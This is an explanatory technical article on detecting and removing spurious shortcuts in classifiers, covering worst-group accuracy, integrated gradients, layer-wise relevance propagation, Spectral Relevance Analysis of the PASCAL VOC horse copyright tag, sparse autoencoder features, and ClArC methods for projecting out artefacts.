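# Finding and removing spurious shortcuts: relevance maps in image classifiers and sparse features in language models

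## What a shortcut is, and two ways of looking for one

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. It might sort photographs by the animal in them, or biographies by profession. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn to sort from labelled examples without being told which properties should decide the label. A shortcut, or spurious correlation, is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a standard example, a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays. It did well on scans from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan, and some hospitals had more pneumonia than others.

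Reaching right answers through a shortcut is also called Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse in Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. Oskar Pfungst tested the horse in large blinders and reported in *Clever Hans* (1911) that it answered correctly in 89% of 56 trials when it could see the questioner, but in only two of 35 trials when it could not. He traced the horse's right answers to a slight upward jerk of the questioner's head at the correct tap.

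Ordinary tests miss a shortcut because the cue is still present, as it was in the ordinary demonstrations that never exposed the horse. In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons were always in the other two. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes around. Rules based on shape, location or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all fit the original pictures, so testing on more pictures of the same sort can't show which rule the network has learned.

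What counts as a shortcut depends on what people want the classifier to do. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls a correlation between a feature and the label spurious if the people who set the task do not regard that feature as relevant, however strong the correlation is. A model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on such a correlation. If the task is to separate waterbirds from landbirds by the look of the bird, water in the background is a spurious cue, even though waterbirds really do spend more time near water. If the task were to sort birds by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the plumage the spurious one. Other spurious correlations come only from the way somebody collected the data, as when one photographer signs all the waterbird pictures. In both cases, somebody who understands the task has to judge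 which cues are legitimate, because the data alone do not settle it. The methods described below differ mainly in what they show that person.

### Worst-group accuracy

A classifier's average accuracy can be high even when a shortcut causes serious errors. The invented counts below are for a classifier that sorts 1,000 test photographs into cows and camels. Most of the cows stand on grass, and most of the camels stand on sand.

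| Animal | Background | Photographs | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | Grass | 475 | 470 | 98.9% |
| Cow | Sand | 25 | 5 | 20.0% |
| Camel | Sand | 475 | 465 | 97.9% |
| Camel | Grass | 25 | 10 | 40.0% |
| All | | 1,000 | 950 | 95.0% |

The classifier scores 95% overall but gets four out of five cows on sand wrong. A rule that used only the background would also score exactly 95%, so the overall score is not evidence that the classifier has learned anything about cows. If each row had the same number of photographs, the classifier would score about 64%.

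Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the combination of label and shortcut where the classifier does worst, here 20%. This form of the measure owes much to Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), who in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* divided their data into one group for each pairing of a label with a spurious attribute. For one test, they pasted cut-out photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, so that waterbirds mostly appeared on water and landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images had a waterbird on land. A standard network scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. When the task was to tell blond hair from dark in photographs of celebrities, with gender as the spurious attribute, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. The same networks were at least 99.9% accurate on every group in their *training* data, so checking accuracy on the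 training set would not have revealed the problem.

### Dividing an answer among its inputs

One way to look for a shortcut is to ask which parts of an input a classifier's answer depended on. Attribution methods divide a model's output among its inputs or its internal parts. They can give a number to each pixel of a photograph or each word of a text. A picture of the pixels' numbers is called a relevance map, or saliency map.

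The simplest ingredient is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly. In a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, each input's exact contribution is its value multiplied by its weight. In a deep network, the gradient takes the place of the weight, so gradient times input is a natural first try. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows how this can fail, using the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the method assigns x no contribution, although x is the only reason the output is 1 and not 0. Similarly, if a single cue has already made a classifier certain of its answer, the gradient at that cue could be zero.

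Their remedy, integrated gradients, measures the gradient along a whole path instead of at its end. The user picks a baseline input x′ that stands for the absence of information, such as an all-black image, and moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input x. For a model F, the attribution to input number i is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

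where α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the real input). In the one-variable example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The integral is therefore 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the full change in the output. This holds in general: the attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice a computer replaces the integral with an average over a few dozen or a few hundred points on the path.

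With two inputs, the method has to divide the credit between them. Take a model whose output is the smaller of its two inputs, F = min(x₁, x₂), with the baseline at (0, 0) and the real input at (1, 3). The path runs through the points (α, 3α), where x₁ is always the smaller, so the output rises with x₁ at a rate of 1 and does not respond to x₂. The attributions are 1 × 1 = 1 for x₁ and 3 × 0 = 0 for x₂, and they add up to the output, which is 1. A rival method from economics, the Shapley–Shubik rule, raises the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages the results. The output rises only once both inputs have been raised, so whichever goes last gets all the credit, and averaging over the two orders gives each input ½, which also adds up to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is "somewhat subjective", and a relevance map depends on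 that choice.

Relevance maps are also hard to interpret in practice. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not think of an experiment that would distinguish a fault in the model from a fault in the attribution method. Someone who sees a map highlight an odd region has the same problem. A map also covers only one image at a time. It marks a region, and the viewer must work out what matters about it (the colour, the texture, the object in it) and whether the same thing happens in thousands of other images.

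### Dividing an activation into features

The other way to look for a shortcut is to examine the inside of the network. A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activations. A neuron is one position in that list. If each neuron stood for one recognisable thing, a person could inspect the neurons that drive a classifier's output and pick out the ones that stand for shortcuts.

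A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. Each neuron then belongs to many combinations. This works because any one input contains only a few of the concepts.

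If concepts are combinations of neurons, the thing to look for is a direction in the space of activations, and this is what researchers in the field mean by a feature. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that searches for such directions. It takes in the activations of the model under study and learns to rewrite them as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. In the notation of Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, it splits an activation vector x as follows:

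$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$$

Each **v**ᵢ is the direction of one feature and has length 1. The number fᵢ(**x**) is the feature's activation, or how strongly it is present in this input, and is zero for most features most of the time. The vector **b** is a constant bias, and **ε**(**x**) is the error, the part the dictionary failed to capture. Training reduces the error while penalising large feature activations, so the sum has few nonzero terms. The dictionary has many more features than the activation has dimensions. Marks and colleagues used 64 times as many, and their error term still held between 1% and 15% of the variance in the activations. Training doesn't use human concepts, so people name the features afterwards by reading the inputs on which each one is most active.

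Ablating a feature means setting its activation to zero, or to its average over a dataset, and running the rest of the network on the altered vector. Suppose an activation vector is (4, 4), and a feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) has an activation of 5. The feature contributes 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), so setting it to zero leaves (1, 0). If the feature's average activation is 1, replacing 5 with the average leaves (1.6, 0.8). Zero is the simpler choice, but it can produce a vector unlike any that the later layers processed in training. Ablation doesn't change the bias, the error term or the other features, so any part of a shortcut that is in the error term, or in a feature that nobody recognised, keeps working.

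A dictionary has far too many features for anyone to read, so Marks and colleagues used attribution here too. They applied integrated gradients to the features instead of the pixels or words, and estimated how much the output would change if each feature were set to zero. A person then needs to look only at the features with the largest effects. This ranks features by their influence on the answer, as a relevance map does for pixels or words.

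Researchers now disagree about whether a second network is necessary. Marks and colleagues studied how a small language model makes verbs agree with their subjects. They found that fewer than 100 features and error terms explained most of its performance, while explaining half of it took around 1,500 neurons. Paid raters also found the features easier to interpret. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, trace much of the gap in numbers to where earlier work had measured the neurons. Each layer contains an MLP, whose output mixes together its hidden units, and earlier comparisons usually used that output. On the same kind of grammar task in a larger model, using the hidden units instead made the necessary set about 100 times smaller, and with a better attribution method, roughly 200 neurons came close to explaining all of the model's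 performance.

Even a small set of neurons could be unreadable. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire, and found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron that fires for both a password-cracking tool and a Gospel adds the word "John" each time. Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), goes further and argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition, including the cat-and-car neuron. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026) by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, reports that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. Within weeks, inneratom-ai (2026) objected in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that the paper's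 sparsity figures come from a single model. Across 23 open models, larger ones needed a smaller share but a larger number of their neurons for each word or word fragment, about twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest. None of this work tests whether a person can spot a shortcut by reading neurons, but it weakens the older assumption that only a learned dictionary would make that possible.

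### Finding, confirming and removing

Researchers usually separate detecting shortcuts from correcting them. Detection covers two quite different situations, so there are three distinct tasks.

A person looking for an unknown shortcut does not know what the cue might be, or whether there is one. Confirming a suspected shortcut is much easier, because the person already thinks that, say, the background matters and only needs to check. A relevance map that would mean nothing to an unprepared viewer may settle the question for someone who knows where to look. Researchers can easily overlook this difference in experiments, because they often plant the shortcut themselves and then conclude that their method has revealed it. A fair test of finding unknown shortcuts needs blinded participants, who are not told which shortcuts the model may use.

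Removing a known shortcut is an engineering problem, and the natural measure of success is worst-group accuracy before and after the repair. Many established repairs assume that the shortcut has already been found. Sagawa and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy on the bird photographs to about 85% by training the network to minimise its loss on whichever group was doing worst, but their method requires a group label for every training image, and assigning those labels requires knowing the shortcut. Delzer and Bender (2026) compared correction methods for image classifiers in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* and found that many are hard to use because they depend on group labels. Labelling by hand is often infeasible, and the automatic tool they tried had trouble with complex features and very small groups. Computing worst-group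 accuracy also requires knowing which cue defines the groups.

Relevance maps have had some famous successes, such as revealing that a classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag on the photographs. But they have done poorly in user studies where nobody had told the participants what to look for. Methods that work on a model's internal features may do better. Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a way to remove a shortcut from a text classifier without knowing beforehand what the shortcut is. A person ablates the features that look irrelevant to the classifier's task. The question is whether such methods can find unsuspected shortcuts, which the maps failed to do in those studies, or can only remove a shortcut that somebody already suspects.

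That comparison usually changes both the method and the material, because the discouraging studies tested relevance maps on photographs, while the encouraging results come from features in language models that classify text. Text may be easier to interpret. If the word "she" is highlighted in a biography, the reader knows at once what the cue is, even without a sparse autoencoder, whereas a highlighted patch of a photograph still needs interpreting. To credit the features themselves, one would want to see them beat attributions to words on the same texts, or relevance maps on the same images.

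## Horse photographs with a copyright tag: clustering relevance maps

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a set of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. Its labels cover 20 classes, such as horses, boats and aeroplanes. About a fifth of the horse photographs have a copyright tag, usually at the bottom left, because they came from the same horse-themed picture site. The tag went unnoticed for almost a decade, until researchers in Berlin drew relevance maps for a classifier that relied on it. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, used the maps to compare two models trained on these classes. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, studied the same two models, tested the tag's effect directly and added a way to search the maps of a whole class.

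### Layer-wise relevance propagation

The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). It starts from the classifier's score for a class and divides that score backwards, one layer at a time, until every pixel has a share. Let z_ij be the contribution of neuron i to neuron j in the next layer, which is neuron i's activation multiplied by the weight of the connection. If neuron j has relevance R_j, the basic rule gives neuron i

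$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

The rule divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions. For each neuron j, the fractions add up to 1, so every layer has the same total relevance, and the pixels' shares add up to the original score. Unlike integrated gradients, LRP divides the score itself and needs no baseline.

Suppose a picture has only two pixels, one on a horse with a value of 1 and one on a tag with a value of 2. They feed two hidden neurons, A and B, which feed the score for "horse":

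- A = (2 × 1) + (1 × 2) = 4
- B = (−1 × 1) + (2 × 2) = 3
- score = (2 × 4) + (1 × 3) = 11

Working backwards, we assign A a relevance of 8 and B a relevance of 3, because those are the amounts they contributed to the 11. The two pixels each supplied 2 of A's value of 4, so each receives half of A's relevance, or 4. B's value of 3 came from −1 for the horse pixel and 4 for the tag pixel, so the horse pixel receives −1/3 of B's relevance, or −1, and the tag pixel receives 4/3 of it, or 4. The totals are 3 for the horse pixel and 8 for the tag pixel, which add up to 11.

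Conservation fixes the total relevance but not how it is divided. One common variant of the rule counts only positive contributions. A's relevance still splits evenly, but all of B's goes to the tag, so the shares become 4 and 7, which also add up to 11. In a network as simple as this one, the basic rule gives the same answer as gradient times input, so the same objection applies when a neuron's output has levelled off.

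Lapuschkin and colleagues used different variants of the relevance method for their two models. One model represents the picture as small patches instead of single pixels, so they spread each patch's relevance evenly over its pixels, which makes that model's maps coarser. Some of the visible difference between the two models' maps therefore comes from how the researchers drew them. A bright area in a map was a good reason to suspect that the model relied on a cue there, but confirming this took a further test.

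### The tag, removed and pasted

The model that used patches was a Fisher vector classifier, a design that predates the success of deep networks. It describes each patch by the edges in it, summarises all the patches in one long list of numbers and applies a linear classifier to the list. The other was a deep neural network. Its developers had trained it on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and the team then adapted it to the PASCAL VOC classes.

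On horses, the Fisher vector classifier had an average precision of 80.45% and the deep network 81.60%. A model would score 100% if it ranked every picture with a horse above every picture without one. On sheep, the deep network led by 74.04% to 49.58%. Someone who saw only the horse scores would conclude that the two models had learned to recognise horses about equally well.

The deep network's relevance lay on the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's lay mostly on the corner with the tag. When the researchers edited the tag out of a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised a horse, and the deep network's output hardly changed. They then pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car on a meadow, which the Fisher vector classifier had labelled correctly, and that classifier's prediction changed from car to horse.

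These edits are stronger evidence than the maps because they change the suspected cue and measure the effect on the output. The team showed the edits on example pictures but did not report how often pasting a tag changes the answer. There is some evidence for the class as a whole, since the Fisher vector classifier found a considerably larger share of the horses when the photograph had the tag than when it did not. The deep network showed little difference.

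The same comparison was misleading for another cue. Many of the horse photographs come from show-jumping events, and both models found more of the horses in pictures with a hurdle. But in the maps, the Fisher vector classifier's relevance fell on the hurdle, while the deep network's fell on the jumping horse and the rider's knees. Photographs with hurdles tend to show the horse from the front, in a tall and narrow outline, and that seems to be why the deep network did better on them. A difference in accuracy between pictures with and without a cue, which worst-group accuracy also measures, doesn't prove that the model uses the cue.

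Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons why only one model took the shortcut. The Fisher vector classifier computes separate features for the whole picture, three strips and four quarters, so it can easily give extra weight to a mark that is always in the same corner. It also learned only from PASCAL VOC, a small dataset, while the deep network had already learned features from ImageNet, whose classes include zebras and sorrel horses.

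Deep networks can learn the tag too. In *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020), Bykov, Müller and colleagues trained VGG16, a standard deep network, on PASCAL VOC 2007 and asked how certain its relevance maps were. Their method uses dropout, a training technique that switches off random neurons. If dropout stays on after training, every run uses a slightly different network and produces a slightly different LRP map. They collected a set of these maps (100 were enough) and took a low percentile of each pixel's relevance. If a pixel's relevance is positive at the 5th percentile, it is positive in at least 95% of the maps.

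In an example photograph of a horse, the tag kept its positive relevance at the 5th percentile, so that relevance is unlikely to be an accident of one particular set of weights. This does not rule out a fault in LRP, which would affect all the maps alike, and Bykov and colleagues did not report removing the tag to see whether the prediction changed. They also knew about the tag from the earlier work, so they were confirming a known shortcut in a new network.

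### Spectral Relevance Analysis

The researchers who first found the tag looked at maps one by one, which is slow and makes shortcuts easy to miss. As Delzer and Bender point out, a map can look sensible just because that picture does not contain the shortcut. With the tag on a fifth of the horse photographs, someone who checked five at random would have about a one in three chance of seeing no tag. If the tag were on 1% of the photographs, the chance of missing it would still be 37% after 100 maps.

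Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the maps of a whole class into groups:

1. Compute an LRP map for every picture of the class.
2. Shrink each map to a grid of 20 × 20 cells by adding up the relevance in each cell. This speeds up the later steps and makes them less sensitive to small differences. Grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50 gave similar results.
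3. Link each map to the few other maps that resemble it most. The number of links grows with the logarithm of the number of maps.
4. Use the eigenvalues of the resulting network of links to judge how many separate groups it contains, and assign each map to a group.
5. Look at the maps and photographs in each group.

The fourth step, spectral clustering, uses the eigenvalues of a matrix called the graph Laplacian, L = D − W. W has a 1 for each pair of linked maps and a 0 for every other pair, and D is a diagonal matrix with the number of links each map has. The number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of groups with no links between them.

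If six maps form two groups of three, with links between all the maps inside a group and none across, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, with one zero for each group. If one map in the first group also has a link to one map in the second, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. All six maps are now connected, but the large jump after the second eigenvalue, called an eigengap, still shows that there are two groups. Real maps rarely fall into completely separate groups, so the analysis relies on these gaps. The team rescaled L, which let them compare classes with different numbers of pictures.

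For the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps, the clear gaps came after the third and fourth eigenvalues, and the team identified four groups:

| Group | Where the relevance lay |
|---|---|
| 1 | The horse and its rider |
| 2 | The copyright tag, in upright pictures |
| 3 | Hurdles and other show-jumping surroundings |
| 4 | The copyright tag, in wide pictures |

The deep network's horse maps formed a single connected group. The photographs also formed one when the team clustered them directly, because photographs resemble each other mainly in layout and colours, and the tag covers very few pixels. Clustering the maps works better here because a small cue that strongly affects the score accounts for much of the relevance in the map.

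The team already knew about the tag before this analysis, so recovering it was a check on the method. The other 19 classes were a better test of finding unknown shortcuts. The team ranked the classes by their second eigenvalue, which is low when a class splits easily into groups. For the Fisher vector classifier, horses came first and boats second, with a noticeable gap before the third class. Most of the relevance in the boat maps was on the water, and the boats themselves often counted as evidence against the label. The classifier labelled a photograph of a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane. But Bach and colleagues had already noticed the reliance on water in individual maps, so this was not a new discovery either.

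Clustering revealed a new shortcut in the deep network, which until then had looked sound. The network's relevance maps for aeroplanes had unusually large eigengaps, and one small group of maps showed strong relevance along the top and bottom edges of the picture. The network accepts only square images, so the team had padded each rectangular photograph by repeating its border pixels. In aeroplane photographs this usually produced plain bands of blue sky, which the network had learned to treat as a sign of an aeroplane. The team had missed this when they previously looked through maps for all 20 classes by hand.

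To confirm the suspicion, they filled out the pictures in other ways:

- On aeroplane photographs, every alternative lowered the average score for "aeroplane", and random noise lowered it most.
- On photographs without an aeroplane, bands of sky blue raised the score.
- The increase was larger for the roughly 3,800 wide pictures, which needed bands at the top and bottom, than for the roughly 900 upright ones, which needed them at the sides.

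The network still relied mainly on the aeroplane, and the team did not report how many wrong answers the bands caused. Even so, this is the study's strongest evidence that clustering helps find shortcuts as well as confirm them.

### What the person still has to do

SpRAy sorts many maps into a few groups and suggests which classes to inspect first, but a person still has to decide whether a group represents a shortcut. The maps that highlight the horse and rider form one cluster and those that highlight the tag form two others, and the eigenvalues don't show which of these are shortcuts. Background knowledge also helps the inspector, since bright edges on an aeroplane picture are much easier to interpret for someone who knows how the team prepared the images. The inspectors here were the method's own developers, whereas a later user study used 200 blinded participants.

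Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, tried to automate more of the search, because ImageNet has too many classes (1,000) to compare eigenvalues by hand. They gave each class a separability score, which is high when its clusters are far apart relative to the spread within each cluster. Several high-scoring classes contained likely shortcuts. The clusters included garbage trucks with the same watermark, cartons with a watermark in Chinese characters, and stoles (a kind of shawl) on shop mannequins, where the relevance was on the mannequin's head.

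The researchers then checked the score against their own judgement of which classes contained a shortcut. Among the 20 classes with the highest scores, the ranking agreed well with their judgement. Among 63 classes chosen at random, and among the 20 with the lowest scores, it did little better than chance, which they attribute to the rarity of shortcuts in those classes. A high score is therefore a good reason to inspect a class, but a low score doesn't show that the class is free of shortcuts. The check also counted any shortcut the researchers overlooked as absent.

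The class "swimming trunks" shows why the final decision is hard to automate. Anders and colleagues divided its relevance maps into 32 clusters and ranked them by how much each one stood out. The top two contained valid pictures of swimming trunks, and the third contained the likely shortcut, bare male upper bodies. A program that flagged only the top cluster would have flagged valid pictures and missed the likely shortcut.

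A shortcut can also be hard to spot when a model uses it on nearly every picture of a class, because there may be no second group to separate it from. The Fisher vector classifier responded to plain background in the upper half of aeroplane pictures, especially at the top left. The eigenvalues gave little sign of this, and Lapuschkin and colleagues noticed it only when they looked closely at a two-dimensional plot of the relevance maps.

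### Shortcuts with no fixed place

The original form of SpRAy compares maps cell by cell, so it works best when a cue is always in the same part of the picture. The copyright tag probably produced two clusters because it lands in different parts of the grid in upright and wide pictures. Pictures with a logo that could appear anywhere might be scattered over many small clusters or form none. Other cues have no specific location. A colour cast covers the whole picture, and a background texture can surround the object or lie behind it. Delzer and Bender note that such cues are hard to tell apart in a map of pixels because they overlap. In a photograph with a greenish tint and a grassy background, for example, the same pixels carry both.

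Anders and colleagues tested a colour shortcut on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each of the ten digits, they coloured 20% of its examples and trained a separate network. They kept the relevance of the red, green and blue channels separate because adding them together, a common way to draw a map, could have hidden the cue. The maps of coloured and white digits separated clearly for six of the ten digits. Some of the other four networks had hardly learned the shortcut, but the network for the digit 8 often mistook other coloured digits for an 8, and SpRAy did not detect that it had learned the shortcut.

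One remedy is to cluster relevance from a layer inside the network, where a cue may have the same representation wherever it appears. The upper-body shortcut for swimming trunks stood out best at an intermediate layer, and simple cues, such as a grey border around mountain-bike pictures, in the pixels. But people can't read relevance in a deep layer as a picture, so the inspector has to infer the cue from the photographs in each cluster. SpRAy was the automatic tool that had trouble with complex features in Delzer and Bender's comparison.

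In one test, a network's activations alone were not enough to detect a shortcut. Anders and colleagues added a small grey patch to 25% of the aeroplane pictures in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and trained a network on the altered set. They then applied an existing method that looks for outliers in a network's activations, without any attribution. It separated pictures with the patch from those without it barely better than chance. The same method worked perfectly when they put the patch on pictures of other things and falsely labelled them as aeroplanes. It probably failed on the real aeroplanes because the patch was only one of several signs of the right label, so those pictures did not stand out.

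*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) also combines attribution with inner activations. It divides the relevance of a prediction among several subspaces, which are groups of directions in the network's activations. In a VGG16 network, one subspace captured the Chinese-character watermark on the carton photographs, and the method detected the watermark better than a version of SpRAy that used a simpler clustering method with four clusters. The researchers had labelled the watermarked pictures beforehand, so the comparison measured how well each method detects a known shortcut.

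## Removing a known artefact from an image classifier

One way to remove a known artefact, such as a watermark, is to delete the pictures that contain it and retrain the classifier. Anders and colleagues point out that this also discards useful information, that there may be few pictures to begin with, and that retraining a large network takes a lot of computation. They proposed correcting the trained network instead, with a family of methods called Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC). These methods look for a direction in the network's activations that represents the artefact, then make the network's output depend less on that direction. They need labels showing which pictures contain the artefact, but not where it is, so they can also handle a colour cast or a change in brightness.

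### A direction for the artefact

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction in one layer's activations that separates pictures with a concept from pictures without it. Been Kim and colleagues introduced CAVs in 2018 to measure how strongly a network responds to a concept that people have chosen in advance. To find a CAV, researchers usually run both sets of pictures through the network up to that layer and train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The CAV is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. Because somebody chose the examples, a CAV has a name from the start, unlike the features of a sparse autoencoder, but it can't reveal a shortcut that nobody has thought of.

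Both sets of pictures should come from the same class. If all the pictures with the watermark showed cartons and all the others showed something else, the CAV would partly represent cartons.

Even then, the direction that best separates the two sets may not be the direction in which the artefact moves the activations. Suppose a layer has two activations. The artefact adds 1 to the first, and the lighting adds the same random amount d to both. Pictures without the artefact are at (d, d) and pictures with it are at (1 + d, d). A linear classifier can separate them perfectly by subtracting the second activation from the first, which corresponds to the direction (1, −1), but the artefact moves the activations along (1, 0). Removing the component along (1, −1) changes the artefact's shift from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), so a later layer that uses the first activation is still affected by half of the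 original shift.

Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, recommend a different calculation, based on covariance:

$$\mathbf{v} \propto \sum_{x} \big(\mathbf{a}(x) - \bar{\mathbf{a}}\big)\,(t_x - \bar{t})$$

Here **a**(x) is the activation vector for picture x, t is 1 if the picture has the artefact and 0 if not, and the bars mark averages. The result points from the average activation without the artefact to the average with it. In the example, this direction is (1, 0) if the lighting is the same on average in both sets. To check the directions, the researchers added artificial artefacts to pictures and measured how the activations of a VGG16 network changed. The covariance vectors scored over 90% against the average change, where 100% means the same direction, and the vectors from linear classifiers scored under 60%.

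### Adding, projecting out and penalising

Two of the three ClArC methods use the same formula. For an activation vector **a** and a CAV **v** of length 1,

$$h(\mathbf{a}) = (\mathbf{I} - \mathbf{v}\mathbf{v}^{\top})\,\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{v}\mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{z}$$

The first term removes the part of **a** that lies along **v**. The second replaces it with the corresponding part of a reference point **z**.

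In augmentative ClArC (A-ClArC), **z** is the average of the pictures *with* the artefact. Training continues for a short period while h adds the artefact to randomly chosen pictures of every class. The artefact then no longer predicts the label, so the network can learn to ignore it.

In projective ClArC (P-ClArC), **z** is the average of the pictures *without* the artefact, and h becomes a permanent extra layer that every picture passes through, with no further training. Suppose **v** = (0.8, 0.6), the average clean picture is at (4, 3), and a picture with the artefact is at (5, 10). Their components along **v** are 0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 3 = 5 and 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 10 = 10. The projection removes the difference of 5 by subtracting 5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (4, 3) from the picture with the artefact. This moves it to (1, 7), where its component along **v** is 5, the same as the clean average's.

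Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), which Dreyer and colleagues added later, leaves the activations alone and changes what the network is trained to minimise:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\Big(\nabla_{\mathbf{a}}\big[\mathbf{m}\cdot f(\mathbf{a})\big]\cdot \mathbf{v}\Big)^2$$

L_class is the ordinary classification loss, f(**a**) is the list of class scores that the later layers compute, **m** selects the classes to correct, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The expression inside the large brackets is the rate at which the selected scores change as the activations move along **v**. When this rate is zero, a slight change in the amount of the artefact does not affect those scores. For example, if the later layers compute a single score, 2a₁ + a₂, the gradient is (2, 1), its dot product with **v** is 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.2, and the penalty is λ × 2.2² = 4.84λ.

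When any of these methods involves further training, the layers up to the chosen one stay frozen. Otherwise, training could change the direction that represents the artefact, and the CAV would no longer match it.

### Early results

Anders and colleagues tried A-ClArC on the coloured-digit networks they had used to test SpRAy. When they coloured every digit in the test set, the accuracy of some networks fell to about 10%, the level expected from guessing. After further training with A-ClArC, all the networks scored close to the 99% they reached on ordinary test pictures.

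On ImageNet, the results varied with the artefact. The team pasted each artefact onto training pictures, then tested the network on pictures that all contained it. A-ClArC clearly helped with the Chinese-character watermark on cartons and with a jigsaw pattern over photographs, where accuracy recovered to about 50%. It made little difference for the watermark on garbage trucks, which had hardly affected accuracy.

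The gains looked larger when the team worked with activations instead of pixels, but that test was partly circular because they simulated the artefact by shifting activations along the same CAV that they had trained the network to ignore. They recognised this and used relevance maps to check what the network had stopped using. Relevance moved off the mannequin's head for stoles, as intended, but it did not fully move away from a coloured pattern on ocarinas, a kind of small flute.

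The same caution applies to the best-known medical example. In ISIC 2019, a collection of skin photographs, colourful plasters appear only next to harmless moles, so a network that relies on them could miss a cancer. Shifting a middle layer's activations along the plaster CAV lowered the average probability of the right class from 0.97 to 0.30, and P-ClArC brought it back to 0.96. But the projection cancels any shift along **v** exactly, whatever **v** stands for. The recovery shows that the projection did little other harm on these training images. The relevance maps of unaltered photographs are better evidence that the projection removed the plaster's influence. In a deep layer, P-ClArC reduced the plaster's relevance and increased the mole's. In the middle layer, it sometimes reduced the mole's relevance as well.

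### When the artefact overlaps with something useful

P-ClArC leaves other concepts intact only if they are orthogonal to **v**, which Anders and colleagues call "a strong assumption". In the worked example, suppose a useful cue raises the first activation by 5, so that a clean picture is at (4, 3) without the cue and at (9, 3) with it. The projection leaves the first point unchanged and moves the second to (5.8, 0.6), which shrinks the distance between them from 5 to 3. A later layer that uses only the first activation now receives a difference of 1.8 instead of 5.

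If c is the cosine of the angle between the useful direction and **v**, the projection leaves √(1 − c²) of the useful direction's length. It removes 2% of the length when c is 0.2, 40% when c is 0.8, as in the example, and all of it when the useful direction lies exactly along **v**. The same loss applies to every picture, including those that never contained the artefact.

In a real case, Anders and colleagues trained a network to tell men from women on the Adience collection of face photographs, where visible shirt collars are far more common on men. Projecting out the collar direction also reduced the relevance of uncovered ears, which tend to appear in the same pictures. The network's overall accuracy fell from 94% because the projection introduced more errors than it corrected. The projection did not reliably reduce the relevance of collars on women, probably because the team had computed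 the collar direction from pictures of men.

Sometimes the examples don't distinguish the artefact from the object being classified. In ImageNet's stole class, every picture with rounded corners showed the same person in the same blue stole. Projecting in an earlier layer removed the corners, but in a later layer it mainly removed the stole.

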